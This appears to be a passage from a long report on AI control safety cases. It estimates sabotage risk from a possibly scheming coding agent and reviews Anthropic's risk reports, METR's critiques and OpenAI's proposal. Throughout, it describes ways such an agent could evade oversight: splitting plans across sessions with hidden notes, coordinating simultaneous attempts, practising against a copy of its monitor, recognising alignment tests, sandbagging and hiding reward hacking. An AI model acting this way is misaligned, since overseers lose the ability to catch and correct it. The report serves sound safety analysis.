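Clymer and colleagues place the limit around the point where models produce work that people can't consistently evaluate, such as thousands of pages of specialised research a day. Monitoring also becomes difficult because reviewers can't easily tell sound work from sabotage. The limit may come earlier for a particular deployment. It may already be close for network security, because both Astra models carried out original research during AISI's test, behaviour AISI had not seen before. A developer whose red team can't match that work has little basis to claim its containment would hold against Astra without monitoring.

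A model with superhuman ability may still fail to beat the red team because it cannot devote enough of its computing power to evasion. Clymer and colleagues mention this possibility but say it is unclear how far it extends. In the worked example, the agent has to spend its sessions on the engineers' tasks, and a monitor reads its written reasoning. The agent would have to develop any long plan either in that reasoning or without writing it down.

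Researchers have tried to measure how much a model can do without written reasoning. *Think Fast*, an earlier project, gave a median forecast that models could pass a 7-minute horizon on such tasks by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the same tasks and puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra's scores were nearly perfect. Half an hour is very little compared with the weeks a red team might spend on its attacks. AISI's test also gives the reply some support. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in that test used 73 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) on experiments and tool-building, and an agent could hardly hide that much activity inside an ordinary coding task.

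The reply is weaker if the agent can pass notes from one session to the next without anyone noticing. It could then divide a plan that would take a person 100 hours into half-hour pieces and carry it out over 200 sessions, or 0.02% of the million in the example. Not every plan can be divided this way, but the company can't rule out such a plan by pointing to how little the agent can do in one session.

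The reply also works better against some outcomes than others. An attack on an unfamiliar network takes hours of trial and error, but a skilled programmer might need less than half an hour to think of a subtle flaw for a file already open on the screen, and the agent's ordinary training in coding has prepared it to do the same. The reply is therefore weakest against subtle flaws in code, the outcome the company most wants to prevent. It is somewhat persuasive when the agent has no lasting memory and its attack would require long experiments, but a developer shouldn't rely on it in other cases.

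A developer can work backwards from these failures to a set of signs that it should stop relying on the argument:

1. New attacks keep beating the full set of safeguards after repeated repairs, and the only repair left would make the agent useless.
2. The agent starts to succeed at the version of the task just below the real one. In the table above, that means getting a flaw past the monitor and one reviewer.
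3. The agent is better than the red team at ordinary security research or long-term planning. The company should then assume that it is also better at planning evasion, even if it does badly when asked to.
4. Reviewers who don't know which changes contain planted flaws can no longer find them reliably at the speed the agent works.
5. The agent reaches the top of the hardest available test of an ability that the argument says it lacks, so the developer can't put an upper limit on that ability.
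6. The agent can plan for as long without written reasoning as the red team needed to devise its best attack.

The third sign is measured on ordinary work because a scheming agent may hold back on tests of evasion. For the sixth, the company has to record how long each successful attack took to devise, which red teams may not do by default. If the best attack took an afternoon, an agent that can plan for half an hour without writing anything down would have to double that limit about three times to match it.

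## Combining the claims into one estimate of risk

The company in the worked example has evidence about its red team, its monitor and the agent's limits. To decide whether to deploy, it has to combine that evidence into a single estimate of the chance of a harmful change over 90 days, then compare the estimate with the maximum it accepts, 0.1%. The arithmetic is short, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

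### Attempts, catches and repeats

Suppose the monitor and the staff who act on its alerts catch 99% of the agent's harmful attempts. Reviewers send back 95% of the flawed changes that get past the monitor, but they take the flaws for ordinary mistakes, so nobody suspects the agent and it can try again in a later session. The catch rate, c, is then 0.99, and the chance that a missed attempt succeeds, s, is 0.05.

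Clymer and colleagues assume that once the safeguards catch an attempt, the developer withdraws all its AI systems until evaluators approve the safety case again. They chose this extreme response to keep the calculation simple. Under this assumption, the agent causes the outcome only if one of its attempts succeeds before the safeguards catch one.

Let P be the chance of that. The first attempt may succeed, with probability (1 − c)s. It may also fail without anyone noticing, with probability (1 − c)(1 − s), which puts the agent back where it started:

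P = (1 − c)s + (1 − c)(1 − s)P

Solving for P gives:

P = (1 − c)s / ((1 − c)s + c)

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters.

| Assumption | c | s | Risk over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every missed attempt succeeds | 99% | 100% | 1% |
| Reviewers send back 95% of missed attempts | 99% | 5% | 0.05% |
| The same, but the agent uses its best attack, which the monitor misses 5% of the time | 95% | 5% | 0.26% |
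| As in the second row, but the deployment ends only at the second catch | 99% | 5% | 0.101% |

Without the reviewers, the risk is ten times the 0.1% limit. With them, it is about half the limit, and the catch rate could fall to about 98% before the risk exceeded the limit. That margin disappears in the third row, which uses the catch rate for the agent's best attack.

The last row shows why the company has to decide in advance what it will do after a catch. It might want to keep the agent running because it has fixed the weakness, or because it isn't sure the change was deliberate. If nothing else changes, each extra catch it tolerates adds another 0.05%. The same increase applies if managers who want to keep the agent decide that the first catch was an honest mistake. The safety case should therefore define what counts as a catch and specify who decides.

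Repeated attempts add almost nothing to the risk when the monitor's catch rate is high, because the agent rarely gets a second try, but they add much more when the catch rate is low. At a catch rate of 20%, a single attempt would succeed 4% of the time, but an agent that could keep trying would succeed about 17% of the time.

The formula also uses the same odds for every attempt. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model can learn about the control measures from a failure nobody notices. They suggest allowing for this by giving the model a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds. In the tests described earlier, an agent with a copy of the monitor to practise on got past it 30% of the time. If the agent learned as much from a single unnoticed failure, the risk would rise only from 0.05% to about 0.07%, because fewer than 1% of first attempts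 end in an unnoticed failure. But if the agent could practise before its first attempt, the risk would be about 2.1%.

Finally, the formula assumes that attempts come one at a time. The company runs about 460 sessions an hour, so if it needs an hour and a half to stop the agent after the first catch, roughly 690 more sessions could each make an attempt. If they all did, the chance of at least one success would be about 29%, even though the safeguards would catch nearly all of them. Ten simultaneous attempts would be enough to bring the risk to 0.5%. A company that relies on stopping after the first catch therefore also needs evidence that copies of the agent can't coordinate the timing of their attempts, or it has to hold every change to security-critical code until the monitor has cleared it and no alert is outstanding.

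### When safeguards fail together

The 0.05% figure is the monitor's 1% miss rate multiplied by the reviewers' 5% miss rate. This is correct only if the reviewers catch the flaws that the monitor missed as often as they catch other flaws. They probably don't, because a flaw subtle enough to get past the monitor is also more likely to get past a person.

In a correlated failure, several safeguards fail at once from a common cause. Suppose that one attempt in 200 is so subtle that the monitor and the reviewers always miss it, and that they fail independently on all other attempts. If their overall miss rates are still 1% and 5%, testing each safeguard separately would give the same results as before.

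| | No common cause | Common cause in 0.5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses | 1% | 1% |
| Reviewers miss | 5% | 5% |
| Both miss | 0.05% | 0.52% |

The chance that both miss is ten times higher, and more than five times the company's limit. The separate tests would not reveal the difference.

A much weaker connection would also matter. If a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, then:

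P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With miss rates of 1% and 5%, a correlation of 0.023 doubles the joint miss rate from 0.05%, its value under independence, to 0.1%. A correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, raises it to about 0.27%.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reported that experiments had found some benefit, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also saw clear evidence of some increase in reliability over a single version. One reason the benefit was limited was that separate teams made similar mistakes. Another was that some inputs are harder than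 others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicated.

Difficulty is a bigger problem for a control argument because a scheming agent can choose an attack that both safeguards are likely to miss. The safeguards might also fail together because the monitor and the reviewers rely on the same incomplete list of security-critical files, or because the reviewers read less carefully when the monitor has approved the change.

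Clymer and colleagues give a rule for combining probabilities that avoids assuming independence:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

Here the company needs the reviewers' miss rate for attempts that the monitor has already missed. The reviewers would have to stop 59 such attempts in a row to support a miss rate of at most 5% with the usual 95% confidence. If the monitor misses 1% of attempts, the red team would need about 5,900 attempts to get 59 past it. Switching the monitor off and sending the reviewers 59 ordinary flaws would be quicker, but it would not measure how often they miss the flaws that the monitor misses.

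The company also can't easily take the figure from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini considered estimating dependence from earlier projects and concluded that keeping it low in the past doesn't make it almost certain to be low in the next project. Without a measurement, the safe assumption is that the reviewers miss everything the monitor misses, which puts the company's risk back at 1%. Any lower estimate needs a reason, such as evidence that the reviewers look for different signs, use different information and don't know what the monitor decided.

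### Taking credit for alignment

So far the calculation has assumed that the agent is scheming. The company may think this is unlikely, especially if the agent has passed every alignment test, and may want to multiply the risk by the probability that the agent schemes.

Suppose the company starts with a 10% probability that its model is scheming, and that its tests flag a scheming model half the time and never flag an aligned one. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be scheming, and the tests would flag 50 of them. Of the 950 models that passed, 50 (5.3%) would be scheming. If the tests flagged 90% of scheming models, 10 of the 910 that passed (1.1%) would be scheming.

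In general, if π is the starting probability and d is the share of scheming models that the tests expose:

P(schemes, given that it passed) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

If the tests expose a fraction d of scheming models, passing them multiplies the odds that a model is scheming by 1 − d. To lower the probability of scheming from 10% to 0.1%, the tests would have to expose about 99.1% of scheming models.

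Multiplying by 5.3% would reduce the risk from the agent's best attack from 0.26%, which is too high, to 0.014%, well within the limit. The company could even dismiss its reviewers, accept a 1% risk from a scheming agent, and still report a total risk of about 0.05%.

There is a reasonable argument for letting alignment evidence lower the risk estimate. The limit applies to the real chance of harm, and an estimate that treats every model as a schemer overstates that chance. A company that ignored alignment evidence might spend a great deal on guarding a harmless model, or turn down a useful deployment for no benefit.

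The main objection, raised earlier, is that nobody knows how to measure the probability of scheming. If the starting figure were 50% instead of 10%, the agent would still have a 33% chance of scheming after passing tests that expose half of schemers. Simulations give some reason not to start close to zero. Anthropic has published case studies of covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes its work instead of refusing or raising a concern, but a staged scenario at a fictional AI project can't show how often this would happen in a real one.

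The two factors are also connected. A scheming model that passes the tests has hidden its intentions from people who were looking for them, so it is probably better than the average schemer at getting past a monitor. The company can't multiply the share of schemers that remain after testing by a catch rate it measured on models that were easier to catch.

### How much a passed alignment test is worth

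The value of d depends on why a scheming model would fail. *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that, to trust a test of a model's behaviour, the tester needs a reason to believe the model isn't gaming it, and that this reason can't come from other tests of the same kind, because a model that games one test could game the rest.

In an extreme example, which the essay credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. Testers can't show the model those factors, so no behavioural test would expose it, and d would be zero however many tests they ran. The essay also describes a less extreme case, a model that assumes it is in a test until it sees very strong evidence of deployment.

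Test failures can be correlated, just as safeguard failures can, so running more tests helps less than it would if the tests were independent. Ten independent tests that each exposed half of schemers would together expose all but about one in a thousand. But if a model that recognises one test recognises all ten, the ten tests together expose only half of schemers, and the probability of scheming stays at 5.3%.

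The evidence from real tests gives little support for a high value of d. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment tests as tests. In July it reported that its tests for precursors of scheming had limited power to predict the results of its tests for scheming itself. A good result on a simple test may therefore be weak evidence about a more complicated situation.

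A model's record may also improve without the model becoming more aligned. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a July 2026 paper on whether visible misbehaviour has fallen because models are becoming aligned or only because they are getting better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. The paper reports that reinforcement learning of the kind developers use in production increases reward-seeking. This doesn't show that the models are scheming, but a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it may behave differently when it expects no grader.

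Tests can also flag aligned models. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute over the rigour of scheming research that followed a critical paper from AISI. Some researchers defended their methods and said the criticism should not apply to all scheming tests. If a contrived scenario sometimes provokes bad behaviour from a model with no hidden goals, the assumption that aligned models always pass is wrong. A 20% false-alarm rate would raise the 5.3% in the example only slightly, to 6.5%, but false alarms also make it easier for a developer to explain away a real one.

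Testers also don't usually report their results in the form that the formula needs. In its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. A comparison like this can help show that a new model is worse, but it gives no probability of scheming unless someone already has one for the older models.

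The company should therefore show that it meets its limit with the probability of scheming set to 1, and report alignment evidence separately. If it can meet the limit only by counting that evidence, its case depends partly on the model being trustworthy, and reviewers should judge it on that basis.

### Confidence in the argument itself

An estimate of 0.05% doesn't apply if the argument behind it is wrong, for example because the sandbox leaks, the list of files is incomplete or the red team missed an easy attack. Feakins and colleagues list an assessment of confidence as a characteristic feature of safety cases in older industries.

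*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between risk and confidence. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how far to trust the forecast. People would still need this measure of confidence if the forecast were itself a probability.

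They tried to calculate such a figure for a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for hacking. The fragment's main claim is that if criminals used the AI for a new type of attack, the developer would detect it and take the AI offline within seven days. The argument for this claim has seven parts: three claims that rest directly on evidence and four side-claims that justify its steps.

The product method multiplies the confidence in each part of a safety case, which assumes that the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound on overall confidence. In one fragment of a safety case, the illustrative confidence levels for the three evidence-based claims were 60%, 90% and 80%, with some doubt also allowed for the side-claims. The product method gave about 20% for the fragment as a whole.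 The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lower bound was zero.

With either method, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts to reach 95% confidence in the fragment. They thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, and a full safety case has many more parts. They also warned that 95% might be far too low for a serious risk.

The worked example shows how much too low the estimate could be. Littlewood and Strigini suggest handling a doubtful assumption cautiously, by counting the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. The company's risk is then at most 0.05% plus its total doubt about the argument. To stay within 0.1%, the company would need to be about 99.95% sure that the argument is sound. If the argument had seven equally doubtful parts, the company would need to be about 99.993% sure of each. None of the evidence described so far justifies anything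 close to that much confidence in a claim such as "the red team found the agent's best attack".

The rule is deliberately harsh, since a flawed argument doesn't guarantee a disaster. A less cautious estimate would be:

P(outcome) = P(sound) × P(outcome, if sound) + P(unsound) × P(outcome, if unsound)

With 95% confidence in the control argument, the company stays within its limit only if the chance of the outcome is about 1% or less when the argument is wrong. Evidence of alignment could help meet this condition, because a model that isn't scheming will probably not sabotage the code even if the control argument fails. But tests that leave a 5.3% chance of scheming would not be enough by themselves. Even the more optimistic estimate of 1.1% would put the total slightly over the limit if a scheming agent always succeeded when the control argument was wrong.

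Both methods for calculating confidence also give a lower result with every added claim, so a thorough safety case that states its assumptions scores worse than a careless one that leaves them out. Barrett and colleagues note that the method's designers let people raise the figures by hand to correct for this, but that these corrections are subjective and make results harder to compare. The parts of a safety case may also depend on one another. In Barrett and colleagues' fragment, the same team and budget might support detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown, so a staff shortage could weaken all three.

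Confidence in a claim can rise when two different kinds of evidence support it. In the worked example, the company might review the agent's permissions and have outsiders run a break-in test to support the claim that the agent can't read the monitor's code. Either check could be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than two similar checks would be.

### Why a clean record proves so little

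The company might hope to settle these doubts by experience. If the agent works for 90 days without a harmful change, surely the next 90 days are safer. Littlewood and Strigini showed how little such a record can establish. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer begins with no useful information about it. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, then:

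P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 90 days without a failure, the chance of another 90 days without one is only 50%. To reach 99.9%, the company would need 999 clean windows in a row, which would take about 246 years. (This is a different question from the 95% bound used earlier for red-team tests.)

The starting assumption of ignorance is debatable, since the company does know something about its agent, but Littlewood and Strigini found that other starting assumptions don't close the gap. In one of their examples, an observer who will test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure must almost believe in those odds before testing begins. The confidence then comes from the prior belief, which needs its own justification.

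A developer's track record has the same weakness. If all n earlier projects that used a method succeeded, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose first eight safety cases held up could be 90% confident in the ninth. Even this assumes that the ninth resembles the others, which is doubtful if it covers a stronger model.

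Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so those that remain cause failures less often and are harder to find. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

These results apply to software that does not try to pass its tests. A record without failures is even weaker evidence of safety for a scheming agent, whose failures need not occur at a constant rate.

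About 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held to their basic message in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, though faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Once the number of tests was no longer the obstacle, other doubts mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judged the results could be trusted. The same doubts apply to automated red-teaming.

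### Numbers and judgement

A company might therefore prefer to leave out the numbers and ask experts whether the safeguards seem good enough. Safety engineers have disagreed for decades about whether to use numbers. Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respected thought that putting probabilities on design faults wasted effort and tempted people to deceive themselves. A draft standard for aircraft software set no numerical requirements for software errors because the available methods could not be trusted enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but states that it is difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

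Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty remains even if people stop writing it down. Anyone relying on a standard that requires good practice instead of a number still needs some reason to believe that the practice makes failures rare enough, and they found little hard evidence that it does. They also rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, since what a developer can claim depends on the system and the evidence available.

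Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case because it made people look for the most damaging doubts and decide which to investigate first. They also tried using several language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the process easier to repeat, which helps reviewers, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

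The worked example supports using numbers in this limited way. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.07%. But the calculation shows that a shared cause of failure in the monitor and the reviewers affects the risk far more than another small improvement in the monitor would, and that a slow response to simultaneous attempts could affect it even more. An expert who judged each safeguard separately might have missed both problems and approved them all.

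Littlewood and Strigini recommended, at a minimum, testing how the conclusion changes under different assumptions, including worst-case ones. The company should therefore report a range and say where each input came from. The catch rate came from tests, the independence of the reviewers is an assumption, and the confidence in the whole argument is a judgement. These figures give a range from 0.05% to well over 1%, so the company has not shown that it meets its limit.

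The company could collect more evidence, but some of it would take longer to gather than the deployment would last. Littlewood and Strigini describe another option, which is to avoid needing extremely dependable software. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, operators could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate safety mechanisms. The company could similarly stop the agent from editing security-critical code and let it work on the rest. The company would lose some of the agent's benefit and would still have to show that the agent can't reach those files by another route. But it would no longer need reviewers who almost never miss a deliberate flaw.

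## What Anthropic and OpenAI have argued in practice

The company in the worked example could not show that it met its limit because its range of estimates was too wide. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025 with a real model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said in its report on the model that it did not understand the pathways to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability, so it described the risk in words. That report grew out of earlier work on hypothetical models.

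### Three sketches from 2024

In November 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model capable enough that its developer can't rule out a catastrophe. The developer also can't rule out that the model could sabotage an organisation's work, hide its abilities until deployment or undermine the checks it helps to run. The safety cases therefore can't use an inability argument, and every test has to work on a model that may be trying to defeat it.

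In one sketch, the developer breaks the model's internal activity into components called features, identifies those linked to deception or harmful plans, and ends any session in which the most worrying ones become active. False alarms could make this unworkable, because a feature for harmful intent might also become active when the model writes about Voldemort. The developer also has to avoid using the features in training, or the model may learn not to trigger them.

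In another sketch, about incentives, Anthropic tries to rule out one way a model could become malign, in which the model learns many personas from its original training data and later training strengthens a malicious one. Anthropic would have preferred to show directly that a model isn't malign, but it knew of no promising way to do that in general. Even if the argument succeeded, the model could still become malign in some other way.

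In the control sketch, the developer accepts that the model may be a hostile and strategic deceiver, and tries to limit the harm it can do. The developer has to establish or assume that:

- the models it uses as monitors will not commit sabotage;
- it can restrict the model to uses whose dangers it has analysed;
- its tests bring out the model's full skill at evading the monitor;
- the model can't tell simulated situations from high-stakes real ones.

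The last condition is especially demanding, because a scheming model could exploit even a partial ability to tell simulations from real use. For example, if it misbehaves only in a kind of situation that it can recognise and that is 100 times as common in real use as in the simulations, the developer needs about 100 times as many simulations to have the same chance of seeing it misbehave. Anthropic thought it would be very difficult to make simulations realistic and varied enough, partly because some might have to be as long as a book.

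It also saw no good way to check whether the model could tell simulations from real use. A classifier trained to separate the two may pick up differences that the model couldn't exploit, while asking the model to tell them apart may miss differences that it could exploit.

If the safety case succeeded, the developer would conclude that the model can't have more than an X% chance of causing serious harm without more than a Y% chance of getting flagged. Anthropic did not specify X or Y. Even with a low X and a high Y, such as 0.1 and 90, a model that doesn't mind getting caught can still try to cause harm, so the developer also has to show that the model would be flagged before it causes the harm.

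Anthropic listed other drawbacks. Restricting the model's uses costs revenue and may prevent very beneficial deployments. The developer might have to delay a release because its monitoring isn't accurate enough, even if it has almost no evidence that the model is a threat. A control argument also doesn't show what the model could do without the restrictions. A malign model could underperform in every test until it was confident that someone had stolen it, so the developer needs separate evidence about its abilities.

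Anthropic thought that none of the three sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage, and it expected a real safety case to combine them.

### The report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its first complete argument about a real model, Opus 4, in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained that they called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance, while they aimed only to describe the current level. The report was for practice, since Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would require such an argument. The model had already been available for about five months, so the report could not have informed the decision to release it.

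Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It made three main claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when prompted to do so.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

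The evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable included everyday mistakes. It sometimes got two-digit or three-digit arithmetic wrong or tried to use functions that don't exist in common programming libraries. Such mistakes matter because a long plan can fail if one step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time, but it still succeeds 95% of the time if the harm takes a single step. Anthropic therefore claimed strong reassurance against long, careful sabotage and less against one-off actions. It was least able to rule out the model leaking the company's confidential information.

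The claim about concealment drew on three sabotage tests. In one, Opus 4 had to commit sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did extremely badly in the conditions most like real deployment with intermittent monitoring, but was somewhat competent when it could easily foresee which work would go unmonitored. This supports the earlier point that a gap in coverage is most dangerous when the agent can recognise it.

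Anthropic based its claim about Opus 4's goals largely on an alignment audit, which examined the model's behaviour for signs of dangerous aims. It acknowledged that the model might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. That exception would be serious in the worked example, where a single harmful change is enough.

None of the three claims is a control argument. Monitoring is part of one of the four supports for the conclusion. The other three are the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals and its similarity to earlier models. Anthropic described its monitoring and security measures as "incomplete but nontrivial", and said that substantially weakening any one of the four could substantially increase the risk.

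Monitoring worked and the audit was credible partly because Opus 4 was bad at concealment, so a more capable model could weaken several supports at once. Anthropic thought that models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments and safeguards, and it took the test awareness of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as a warning sign. It extended the report to Opus 4.1 but not to those two models.

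### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and that each of the nine pathways contributed little to it. It agreed with the claim about complex tasks but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals.

METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that the model never writes down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would need written reasoning to devise a way of hiding its motives, and that somebody would notice that reasoning. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal might come naturally to the model or be a habit learned in training. The model could then do what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, with very little outward sign. Recognising a test might be just as easy. The claim about concealment covers only complex tasks, so it doesn't rule out either behaviour. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident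 that Opus 4 had not recognised the alignment tests and adjusted its behaviour.

METR also described how such a habit could arise. During training, models sometimes exploit flaws in how their work is graded, which developers call reward hacking. Anthropic trained against the cases it caught, which may have taught Opus 4 to exploit flaws when it could and to be very careful about revealing it. Anthropic's main evidence against this was that mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as reward hacking in its code. Anthropic would have expected the mentions to fall faster if the model was learning to hide. METR did not think it was obvious which should fall faster. Its objection seems right, because a model could learn to hide both at the same rate.

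Anthropic had also tried its auditing methods on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, and the auditors found the faults. METR was not surprised, because the faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. Finding them is weak evidence that the auditors would find a rare or sophisticated form of misalignment.

METR's objections became fewer as it and Anthropic worked through drafts. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists three and nine, some of them new. METR did not think any of the issues would change the conclusion. It recommended two steps that a control argument would need. Anthropic should measure how well its monitors work against model organisms or known incidents, and it should say which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence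 turned out to be wrong.

Despite its doubts, METR accepted the conclusion because of experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. Its agreement therefore can't carry over to a much more capable model, even one with the same audit results.

### Why three separate arguments did not work

According to Bowman, who co-wrote the report, Anthropic originally planned to make three largely independent arguments in it, based on capability, alignment and control. This plan is attractive because a mistake in one argument would not invalidate the other two.

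In practice, none of the three was strong enough:

- **Capability.** Bowman thought this argument was becoming dubious for simple sabotage. With no monitoring and nobody trying to stop them, models could do "a lot of quite scary things".
- **Alignment.** This argument almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions waiting to emerge. But he couldn't rule out that something in one conversation would throw a model off its normal persona and that the model would then find an opportunity to do damage.
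- **Control.** Bowman knew what a convincing argument would require, but he thought that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, had all the infrastructure for it. Privacy, infrastructure and response time still involved difficult trade-offs.

His judgement about control dates from November 2025. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring substantially, so the infrastructure may be less of an obstacle now.

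The team defended a few dozen small claims and, for each pathway, wrote a couple of pages explaining how the relevant claims together implied that the risk was low. This let the team use each piece of evidence where it was strongest. For example, unreliability on long tasks is good evidence against a model copying itself to an outside server and running there, but poor evidence against a leak. But a reader can't easily judge how strong the case would be without one kind of evidence. METR similarly complained that the report did not say which evidence was critical.

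The work took about six months, twice as long as the deployment in the worked example. The team spent most of the last several months gathering information by talking to hundreds of people. It went through strange things the model might do and asked who would see them, whom those people would tell, whether anyone would get paged and how quickly they would respond. It found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the pathways.

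Anthropic had been working on safety cases for misalignment for more than two years, so Bowman advised other developers to start well before they need the result. He expected later reports to take less time, and Anthropic has committed to producing one for every future model that advances the frontier.

### How the later reports shifted the weight

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, also makes three main claims, but these concern prior expectations, the alignment assessment and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The prior expectations are based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. Limited reliability on complex tasks was a main claim about Opus 4, but in the new report it supports the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined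 the assessment.

Anthropic now relies mainly on a trustworthiness argument, supported by an inability argument that the model couldn't have faked good behaviour in the assessment. This change makes sense as models improve, because it may be easier to show that a model can't fool a careful assessment than that it can't do serious damage. But if Opus 4.6 could recognise the alignment tests and adjust its behaviour to pass them, the assessment would provide little evidence that it is trustworthy, and Anthropic would have to rely on its prior expectations and its safeguards.

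METR reviewed this report twice, once in the version of 11 February and once in a revised version that it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). In the later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but that further analysis would improve some parts.

The rating changed with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's update called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted by the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic divided the evidence into background expectations, the monitoring of training and the model's relevant capabilities, which include reasoning that people can't read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. A scheming model would need all of these capabilities, so this part of the update again concerns whether the model could hide its misalignment.

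Training monitoring covers the environments and data that shaped the model. It can show whether training was likely to teach bad behaviour, which makes it evidence about the model's goals. It doesn't show that anyone would catch a harmful action once the model was in use, so it gives little support to a control argument.

According to Redwood Research's analysis of the update, Anthropic relied on the alignment assessment to conclude that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, reasoning that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. This amounts to claiming that the tests expose nearly all scheming models. In the earlier example, tests that exposed 90% of them still left about a 1% chance of scheming. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm a scheming model could do under the safeguards, which developers can assess with a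 control argument.

Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected two passages that readers might have taken to cover all future alignment risks. The passages concerned only the risks from alignment failures like those Anthropic had already identified in Mythos Preview. This matters because a plan for fixing known failures may not help with unknown ones.

In June, Anthropic made a smaller correction to its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Ratings in words can hide changes in risk. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, although it thought the risk had risen with Mythos Preview. An increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 could leave the rating unchanged, and readers would not know whether the safeguards had kept pace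 with the models.

Outside review can also fall behind new models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. The report makes claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate AI research before fully automating it. But METR reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April, when the update on Mythos Preview was already almost three weeks old.

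Anthropic published another risk report in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi found some of the new information alarming but was glad that Anthropic had disclosed it. He considered the report a moderately positive sign, provided that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, a condition that readers can't check without access to the company's records.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

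Anthropic's reports mostly cover models already in use, while OpenAI's proposal applies to models still in training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for a requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It called such cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

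The proposal followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express describes its three parts, which are alignment training, containment and monitoring.

OpenAI regards alignment training as the first line of defence. It argues that developers should check training data, both by hand and with AI agents, avoid rewarding models for reward hacking, and penalise models that try to exploit their training environments. They should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

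The rule about graders addresses part of METR's worry about Opus 4. But if graders penalise only the exploits they notice in a model's actions, training may still favour exploits that are harder to notice.

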